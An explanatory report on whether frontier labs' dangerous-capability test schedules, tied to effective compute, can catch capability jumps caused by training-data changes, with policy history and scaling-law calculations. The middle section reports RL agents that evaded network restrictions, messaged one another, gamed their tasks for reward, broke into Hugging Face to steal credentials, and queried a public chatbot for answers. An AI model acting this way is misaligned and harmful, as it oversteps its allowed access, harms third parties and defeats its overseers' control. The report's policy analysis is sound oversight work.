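# Can tests scheduled by effective compute catch sudden capability gains from training data?

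## How models are trained and why they are tested before training ends

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous capabilities, such as seriously helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or carrying out AI research on their own. Several companies have at some point tied the timing of these tests to effective compute, which is roughly the computation a fixed baseline recipe would need to produce an equally good model. The company would test again whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor, such as two or four. This schedule works if capability rises fairly steadily with effective compute. It could fail if a change in the training data (new sources, text written by other models, a special mixture near the end of training) gave a model a dangerous ability between tests.

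### One training run from start to finish

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, starting with pretraining. The developer gathers text and code, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, calculates which way to change each weight to make that token more likely, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the change. A large training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

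Training loss measures how far off the model's predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. The loss is 0 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

Companies usually don't publish their loss figures, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released some. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's main evaluation set, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki credits the newest of the three models with answering long-open mathematical questions, though the gain in probability looks modest. The figures apply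 only to one fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that other developers' scores may be hard to compare with these, because each company uses its own mix of training data and splits text into tokens differently.

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. For an ordinary language model, a common estimate of pretraining compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per weight for the prediction and about four more to work out the corrections to the weights. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6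 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula doesn't account for the content of the tokens, so a page of advertising copy takes as much compute to train on as an equally long page of a virology textbook.

The data mixture is the share of the corpus that comes from each source, such as web pages, code, books and scientific papers. Developers seldom sample sources in proportion to their raw size, and instead repeat good sources and use less of poor ones. In the last part of pretraining, many switch to a late-stage mixture with more mathematics, code, reference works and synthetic data (text that a model wrote or rewrote), usually while lowering the learning rate towards zero. They concentrate scarce, high-quality text here because they expect it to have the most effect when the weights are settling and little training remains to overwrite what the model has learned. This stage can account for a small share of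 the run's FLOP count even when it changes test scores substantially.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training makes that model useful. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on worked examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks now require the model to run code, edit files or search for information, often in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the code can affect. Pachocki regards prompting, fine-tuning and RL as ways to bring out what the model already learned in pretraining. That view is open to dispute, and Hindustan Times notes that a pretraining measure may miss significant gains from post-training.

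Throughout the run, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment of training. If the run crashes, it can resume from the last checkpoint. Each checkpoint is also a complete model that someone can test, fine-tune or steal while the run continues. Outsiders are beginning to get access to checkpoints. OpenAI has agreed to let four independent evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) work with internal material that includes them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

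### What the tests measure, and what a result obliges a company to do

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve developers and finds that the three most common concerns are help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and automated AI research. In biology, for example, experts may judge a model's long answers, or researchers may run an uplift trial, which compares how far novices get on a task with and without the model.

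Scoring is easiest to see in cybersecurity. OpenAI has used ExploitGym, a set of 898 practice tasks. Each task gives the model a piece of software and hides a string of characters, called the flag, where the model should be able to read it only by finding a weakness in the software. A task counts as solved when the model returns the flag, and a natural overall score is the share of tasks solved. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had between them solved 700 of the tasks at least once, and no model had solved the other 198.

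Such a score can be too high or too low. The public version of ExploitGym also checks whether the model used the intended weakness, but OpenAI's in-house grader checked only the flag, so a model that got the flag another way would have scored without showing the skill. A score that is too low because the testers did not bring out everything the model can do is more worrying for safety. Testers try to prevent this through elicitation, which is the use of fine-tuning, prompting and tools to bring out a model's abilities. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) included elicitation in its definition of the next level of danger. A model belonged there if it already had the dangerous ability or could acquire it through extra post-training costing less than 1% of the original training.

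Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, the level at which they say stronger safeguards become necessary. Some thresholds are numbers, such as the 50% success rate on a list of tasks that Anthropic's 2023 policy set for early signs of autonomous replication. Many are descriptions, so somebody has to judge whether a set of scores meets them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, has two levels. A model at the "High" level in biology could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it must also have suitable security for the model during development. A model at the "Critical" level could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing such a model, whether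 or not it plans to release it.

Nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Some of what these policies contain is now law or official guidance. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

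In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That month, facing both this evidence and a security incident, the company slowed some of its most advanced training runs and, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, so the duties it sets may change.

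### Why a test before release comes too late

If the only danger came from customers, one thorough test before release would do. Anthropic's 2023 policy separated that danger, which it called deployment risk, from "containment risks", those that arise from merely possessing a powerful model. A thief could copy the weights, and would then have the model without the filters and account bans that surround the public version. Or the model could escape during internal use. Anthropic therefore promised to pause training before a model's capability outgrew the containment measures in place. (It has revised the policy since.)

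Internal use starts well before release, and it can turn up problems that tests have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and gave to a limited group internally. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused its internal deployment.

A much more serious case had already begun in May and June 2026, when OpenAI started RL on several research models that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in these runs (instances of a model working through a task with tools) found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had enabled neither in many of the training environments. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. The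 leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the extent of the agents' behavior, and the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to see what the models could do.

Over the following days, agents looking for solutions to their test tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Of the tasks they mentioned in messages to one another, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI linked the two the next day.

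The model behind most of this was for internal research only, so a rule requiring tests before release would never have applied to it. OpenAI's explanation centres on cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, and agents taking over one another's goals. The incident is therefore evidence about when a model can do harm, not about how new data affects capability. Outside confirmation is partial. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. Readers depend largely on OpenAI's own account of what happened in training in May and June.

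The second case happened during training. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to work from a stored, offline copy of the web bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, most of them containing clues from its task. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, linked the pause to incidents over the summer that OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier, but the company's own report linked it to the September run. Training resumed on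 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November it was conducting a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment and again before external deployment, and it was training frontier models without live internet access.

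### Why the tests are spaced

Developers cannot test every version of a model, because the weights change at every step of training. A serious round of evaluation needs elicitation work, computing time and expert judges, and an uplift trial also needs human participants, so developers leave gaps between evaluations. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, which presented Google DeepMind's first safety framework, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) promised "early warning evaluations" that the company would run "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached".

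How often a developer needs to test a model depends on how much the model's capabilities can change between tests. Pachocki's account of OpenAI's models gives some reason for caution. He wrote that it was not obvious beforehand that particular abilities would appear at particular values of the loss, and he expects more to appear as the loss falls further, including some that OpenAI may not be testing for. A schedule based on effective compute assumes that a given increase in effective compute can move a model only a limited distance towards a threshold. The question is whether that assumption still holds when the developer changes the training data.

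## The testing intervals companies adopted, and what replaced them

### The first rules, 2023 and 2024

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to evaluate them every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and in the tools around a model. Developers train models in a few discrete sizes and serious evaluations are slow, so a developer could train past a threshold when it meant to stop short. Testing at intervals limits this overshoot, and Anthropic aimed to trigger its warnings early enough to leave a safety buffer of 6x.

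If a test gave a warning and the safeguards for the next level of danger weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights at once and later revise the policy, for instance by testing more often. It also expected that more dangerous models might need a round of tests at every doubling of effective compute.

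In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, OpenAI initially committed to evaluating its frontier models at every 2x increase in effective compute during training runs. The blogger thezvi quotes this commitment in full in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, testers would first fine-tune the model for the dangerous skill and then test it with and without its safety measures.

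OpenAI separately rated the risks of cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. A rise in any one rating was enough to trigger the company's commitments, because capabilities in different fields can improve at different rates. This precaution is sensible, but it fits poorly with a testing schedule based on one number for the whole model.

Google DeepMind chose the widest spacing. In the framework Dragan, King and Dafoe presented in May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

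The three compute intervals would put tests at quite different points in the same run. Suppose a developer has just tested a model with 1 unit of effective compute and then trains a successor that will finish at 16. The training method stays the same throughout, so effective compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens processed. A 2x rule requires tests at 2, 4, 8 and 16, or after an eighth, a quarter and half of the run and at the end. A 4x rule requires tests after a quarter of the run and at the end. A 6x rule requires only one test, at 6, three-eighths of the way through, because the next isn't due until 36.

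Developers tend to introduce their late-stage data mixture at the end of the run. If the successor stopped at 15 instead of 16, the 4x rule would require no test after roughly the first quarter of training. The new mixture would then be tested only if the calendar interval or a separate promise to test before release required it.

In *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the French non-profit SaferAI preferred OpenAI's 2x interval to Anthropic's 4x. It pointed to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, which earlier research had found to emerge fully over a 5x increase in compute. SaferAI concluded that some other ability could plausibly change a model's risks within 3x or less, which would make a 4x interval potentially unsafe. The step from 5x to 3x is a guess about abilities that nobody had yet observed. Even without that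 guess, the example counts against a 4x interval, because a change that began just after one test could be mostly complete before the next.

### A quick check before the full assessment

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the 4x figure, lengthened three months to six, and put a cheap check in front of the expensive tests. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains the procedure. In a preliminary assessment, staff would ask whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. There were two ways to qualify:

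- The model did much better on automated tests in fields relevant to the capability thresholds, such as coding and science. "Much better" meant a gain worth at least 4x in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

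Each new model was compared with the last one that had received the full assessment, not the last one released, so small increases added up. If a model was released with 2x the effective compute of the last fully assessed model and its successor doubled that, the successor was at 4x and needed the full assessment, even though neither increase alone would have required it.

A comprehensive assessment began with threat models, which described who might cause a catastrophe, how they might do it, and which missing skills were holding them back. Anthropic then had to gather strong evidence from tests that the model lacked those skills. Its testers needed the resources a realistic attacker would have, and they had to use versions of the model without harmlessness training, since a model may refuse a task it is able to do. Finally, staff informally forecast how much the results would improve before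 the next round of tests. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and make its decision within about a month of the model qualifying as notably more capable.

If the company could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. If the model was only slightly below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could shorten the next testing interval by limiting further training to less than another 4x increase in effective compute.

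This procedure measured performance, so it could detect gains from better training data that a simple count of FLOP would miss. A corpus that raised the scores would count as extra effective compute even if the run took no more arithmetic. But Anthropic planned to combine several datasets into one weighted average, so a sharp gain in one narrow field could leave that figure well under 4x.

### Why post-training ran on the calendar

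Some improvements come after pretraining, and some don't change the weights at all. Users find better prompts, and engineers build better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a long task. Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model, so it didn't include these gains. Anthropic used calendar time to account for them because it had no more precise metric, and said it was still researching one.

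Under that wording, the stage at which new data entered training determined which testing interval applied. The effect of a data mixture used late in pretraining would appear in effective compute, provided that the chosen tests detected it. If the developer instead used the same text for fine-tuning, or turned it into reinforcement learning tasks, it would count only towards the six months. A large gain from post-training data in the first week could therefore go without a comprehensive assessment for almost half a year, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer intervened.

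Anthropic doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its most recent round of evaluations three days late, and that the delay had allowed better elicitation. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step before answering. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be low.

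The trade-off is real, since a test run on time but with poor elicitation can miss an ability that a later, better test would find. But the evidence is thin. It comes from Anthropic itself, which doesn't claim that those basic techniques were missing for lack of time. A longer interval also doesn't guarantee that teams will spend the extra time on better tests.

The move from a three-month to a six-month testing interval also mattered, even though the 4x threshold stayed the same. To illustrate another point, Anthropic later used a hypothetical in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At a steady ninefold rise per year, effective compute doubles in 3.8 months, quadruples in 7.6 months and grows sixfold in 9.8 months. Tests would therefore come due by the calendar before the 4x threshold was reached, under both the old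 interval and the new one, and doubling the interval would halve the number of tests. Real development is less even. A single large training run can increase effective compute several times over in a few months, and the compute rule would then trigger a test first.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind drop their numbers

Google DeepMind removed both of its intervals in February 2025. In the second version of its framework, the company said it intended to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capability over earlier ones.

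OpenAI followed in April with the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has no compute interval. The change log has twelve entries, from new risk categories to fewer safety drills, but doesn't include the removal of the 2x rule. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), comes closest to explaining it. OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs", so its evaluations had to keep up.

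If a modest amount of reinforcement learning can produce a much better model, a developer that waits for training compute to double may test too late. A measure of effective compute that included the effects of reinforcement learning could in principle have captured the gain. OpenAI instead relied on tests that it could run often. It divided its evaluations into automated "scalable evaluations" and slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from a model) or laboratory studies. Each automated test has a preset score that indicates a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for a deep dive.

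Deployment has taken the place of the doubling as the main trigger. The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed. OpenAI gives these examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- any agentic system, including an important one for internal use only, that substantially advances the frontier of capability;
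- a significant change in how an existing model is deployed, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or releasing its weights;
- an incremental update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability.

OpenAI runs the automated tests on any frontier model it plans to release, however small the increase in effective compute over its predecessor. For products, this is stricter than the old rule alone, which let a model gain 1.9x in effective compute without being tested. Coverage is weaker for updates, because OpenAI must first notice that an update brought an unexpectedly large gain. It also assumes that a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. If new fine-tuning data gave such a model a dangerous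 skill, someone would have to suspect it before OpenAI considered additional measures.

OpenAI will now test a suitable checkpoint during training if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. In the beta, OpenAI had promised to test at every doubling of effective compute, whatever the forecast. A capability jump caused by a change in training data is dangerous largely because nobody forecast it, so the new policy is least likely to trigger a test when one is most needed.

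OpenAI's second document, the undated *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations, including those under the EU Code of Practice and California's law on frontier AI. It doesn't set a compute interval either. Covered models go through automated evaluations before deployment, and every six months OpenAI decides whether to update the safety reports on its most capable ones. It needn't update a report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer.

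Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it also commits to updating a report when it has reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One of its examples is a material change in capabilities through further post-training. This provision comes closer than the rest to addressing capability gains from new data, but it applies only after someone has detected the change.

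OpenAI's current practice goes beyond these documents. It now holds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and the review is tied to the decision to move the model, not to any amount of compute.

### Anthropic replaces the interval with reports

Anthropic kept its 4x rule for longer than OpenAI kept its 2x rule. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, dropped the 4x trigger along with preliminary and comprehensive assessments. Under the new version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers of its models, the evidence from evaluations, the safeguards in place and the reasons for going ahead.

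The rewrite rests on Anthropic's argument that the overall danger depends on what all developers do, so the world may end up less safe if one pauses while less careful rivals carry on. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also concluded that a specific list of controls for future capability levels was too rigid, and that it couldn't yet say in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. These reasons help explain why the policy is looser in general, but they aren't arguments against measuring effective compute or using it to decide when to test.

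Under version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, a Risk Report describes the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model, and any internally deployed model that Anthropic has found to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Those internal models include, at a minimum, any that carry out large-scale, fully autonomous research.

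Anthropic does not publish a report with each release, but it publishes a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of finding that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

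The rule for public releases covers biology, but the rule for internal models does not. The scope was wider in February, when reports were to cover internal models with significant additional risks under any of the policy's thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. The narrower rule makes some sense because Anthropic's staff are unlikely to build a weapon with an internal model, but that reasoning doesn't cover theft. Suppose a new corpus of scientific papers gave an internal model a sudden gain in virology and left its other abilities much as they were. Section 3.1 of the policy, which governs scope and timing, wouldn't require a published analysis until Anthropic released the model, and a thief could take the weights well before then.

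The section doesn't cover a model that is still in training and hasn't been deployed, even internally. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test at every 4x increase in effective compute, "including if this occurs mid-training". The company may still run such tests, and the reports must include evaluations of every model they cover, but the policy no longer specifies when during training a test is due.

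In the July revision, Anthropic said it wants the reports to cover a date slightly in the past because it holds them to a higher standard of thoroughness than the system cards that accompany its models, and wants them to stay useful for several months. It made a similar argument in October 2024, when it also accepted longer intervals in return for better work. Anthropic still uses effective compute in its thinking. The hypothetical ninefold year comes from a footnote that explains what it would count as a doubling in the rate of AI progress, one of the signs that AI research has become dangerously automated.

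### Which numbers are still in force

| Company | Version | Date | Compute interval | Time interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | September 2023 | 4x, also mid-training | 3 months |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 | 2x | None given |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 1 | May 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
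| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 | October 2024 | 4x | 6 months of post-training improvements |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2 | February 2025 | None | "Regularly" |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | April 2025 | None | None; tests before deployment |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | February 2026 | None | Risk Report every 3–6 months |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | July 2026 | None | Risk Report every 3–6 months |
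| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Undated | None | Decision on updating reports every 6 months |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI now has a compute interval in force, and Google DeepMind dropped its own in 2025. The remaining fixed intervals are measured in calendar time, and they govern reports and reviews more than tests. Companies now run tests, or analyses outside the regular cycle, mostly when they release a model or when someone judges that a model is "significantly more capable", that it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, or that its risks may have changed.

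Judgement has an advantage over a fixed rule when training data changes. Staff who know they have just added a large collection of biology papers can order a test the same week, whereas under a 4x rule the papers don't affect the timing of tests until they raise measured effective compute. But none of the current triggers includes a change in training data, so a test depends on someone thinking of it and having the authority to insist.

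It is also easier to hold a company to a rule with a number. Anthropic's policy set a three-month testing interval, so the company could report in 2024 that it had finished a round of testing three days late. Anthropic still commissions an outside review, about once a year, of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer can check the date of a Risk Report in minutes, but it is much harder to check whether and when the company should have judged an internal model "significantly" more dangerous.

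## What effective compute measures

To follow a rule that requires a test at 4x effective compute, a company has to be able to tell when a model has reached 4x. The companies that adopted such rules defined effective compute in a few lines each, mostly in footnotes. In 2023 Anthropic described it as roughly the compute a developer would have needed to train the model without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. The company would estimate this by tracking how capabilities scaled, for example through the loss on a test set.

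Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the 2024 document that set the 6x interval, defines effective compute as a measure of a model's performance. It uses scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from the resources used in training, to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into a single figure. Google estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute would correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The common estimate of compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, gives a similar answer. If a developer increases N and D by the same factor, six times the compute requires √6, or about 2.45, times as many of each.

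By version 2.2 of its policy, in 2025, Anthropic had defined effective compute more exactly. A K-fold increase meant that a pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, had improved on relevant tasks by as much as the baseline model would have with K times its training compute. Anthropic called its planned weighted average of datasets an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with another metric.

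None of these definitions covers the content of the training data. Google's includes only the size of the dataset, and it is unclear whether choosing better text counts as a technique under Anthropic's 2023 definition.

### Multiplying inputs or measuring outputs

There are two ways to calculate effective compute, and they treat new data very differently. The first, the input reading, multiplies a run's FLOP count by an efficiency factor estimated beforehand. Anson Ho gives this formula in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that represents his own views. If a run uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer believes its methods are twice as efficient as the baseline's, its effective compute is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

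Forecasters often calculate growth in effective compute by multiplying the growth in training compute by the gains from better algorithms. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), GPT-4 took about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-2, and four years of better algorithms at 3x a year contributed a further factor of about 80, for an 800,000-fold rise in effective compute. Anthropic used the same method in the policy that defined effective compute by performance. A footnote on automated AI research multiplies 4.2x a year for compute, 2.8x for algorithms and 3x for post-training, which Anthropic labelled an informal estimate, to get about 35x a year.

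Calculating effective compute from inputs is convenient because a developer can do it from the training plan and schedule tests in advance, and an auditor can check the FLOP count. But the efficiency factor comes from earlier experiments or an industry trend, so it leaves out any unforeseen gain from data. Two runs with the same FLOP count and the same assumed factor have the same effective compute, even if one used far better text.

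Under the output reading, the developer measures how well the new model performs and estimates how much compute the baseline recipe would have needed to do as well. A gain from data then counts, whether or not anyone expected it, if it shows on the chosen tests. A compute interval has a chance of catching a data-driven jump only under this reading. However, the developer has to keep measuring the model to find out when the next full evaluation is due, and the answer depends on what it measures.

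### From a loss to an amount of compute

The output reading is easiest to follow when the measure of performance is training loss. For a fixed recipe, loss tends to fall with compute along a curve of this form:

L = E + A × C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute would remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. L − E is the reducible loss. A and a are constants. The developer trains the baseline recipe at several scales and picks the values of E, A and a that best fit the results.

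To find the effective compute of a new model, the developer measures its loss and solves the equation for C:

C = (A / (L − E))^(1/a)

For a testing interval, only the ratio between two models matters. If the last fully tested model had loss L₁ and the new one has loss L₂, then A cancels out and effective compute has grown by:

K = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/a)

Suppose that a is 0.05, E is 1.5 and the last tested model had a loss of 2.500, so its reducible loss was 1.000. Four times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 4^(−0.05), or 0.933, so a 4x rule requires a test when the loss falls to 2.433. A 2x rule requires one at 2.466 and a 6x rule at 2.414, so the three companies' loss thresholds are within about 0.05 of one another.

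Small errors in the loss become large errors in effective compute, because the formula raises the ratio to the power 1/a, which is 20 in this example. A 1% fall in reducible loss is equivalent to 1.22x compute. If the measurement is off by 1%, a true 4x can come out as 3.3x to 4.9x, and a true 2x as 1.6x to 2.4x. Anthropic's 2025 policy also had a rule with no margin for such errors. If a model needed stronger security than the company had in place, Anthropic would pause the training of any other model that reached the same effective compute. With a 1% error, the pause could come as early as 0.8x of that level or as late as 1.2x.

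On a large test set, random noise in the loss can be well below 1%. The exponent is harder to pin down. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 on small models. They cite one earlier study that found values from 0.092 to 0.106 and another, with a different tokenizer and different data, that found 0.154. The choice makes a large difference:

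| Exponent a | Fall in reducible loss from 4x compute | Compute equivalent of a 1% fall | Compute equivalent of a 6.7% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7% | 1.22x | 4.0x |
| 0.093 | 12.1% | 1.11x | 2.1x |
| 0.154 | 19.2% | 1.07x | 1.6x |

The same improvement would trigger a 4x rule under the first exponent but not even a 2x rule under the third. A developer that overestimates its baseline's exponent will test too late.

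Changing the training data causes a further problem, because a model's loss depends on how closely the test text resembles its training text. If a developer replaces some web pages with mathematics, the new model may do worse on a test set of web pages while getting better at mathematics. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on corpora from different years and, for this reason, compared them by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, instead of by loss.

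Benchmark scores are noisier than loss on held-out text. At the largest budget Patel and Han tried, a newer training recipe, NeoX, scored below the GPT-2 recipe on the benchmarks despite having the better loss. Benchmarks allow recipes to be compared when the training data changes, which makes loss harder to interpret, but they can rank two recipes in the wrong order. Anthropic's planned set of coding and science datasets would have concentrated on relevant abilities, but someone would still have had to choose the datasets and their weights.

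### How fast the efficiency factor grows

Researchers usually express the value of a single improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which baseline compute would have to grow to give the same benefit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out how to calculate it:

1. Train a model with compute C and without the improvement, using that compute as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance.
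2. Train a model with the same compute and with the improvement, and measure its performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 on a test means that the improved model performs on it like a baseline model with five times the compute. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and could often give only a lower bound on the gain. They also warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra training compute tends to help with everything.

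Other researchers estimate the combined gain from all improvements, usually as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Older and newer models are rarely tested on the same benchmarks, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put models on a common scale. They fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assigns each AI model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and predicts the score from the difference between the two. They then used the capability numbers to estimate how quickly training had become more efficient.

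The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, used trend lines instead. For each level of capability, its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level. The slope gives the yearly rate of catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached. In a third approach, Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments in which they removed innovations from small models one at a time, measured the loss in efficiency, and extrapolated the results to larger models.

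| Source | What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6x; other methods give 10x and 20x | 2x to 50x for the main method |
| MIRI | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025, with post-training | 16x (median) to 60x (weighted mean) | 2x to 200x around a forecast of 20x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small models | 2.1x | No yearly range |
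| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x |
| Epoch AI | All training; Ho's personal best guess | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The figures for Ho and colleagues come from a compilation in Ho's newsletter post, where he acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Developers often don't publish their training compute, models may be tuned to do well on benchmarks, and his earlier work assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that this assumption could have made his estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

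Agreement between estimates isn't always reassuring either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known figures of about 3x to 4x a year match by accident, since two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

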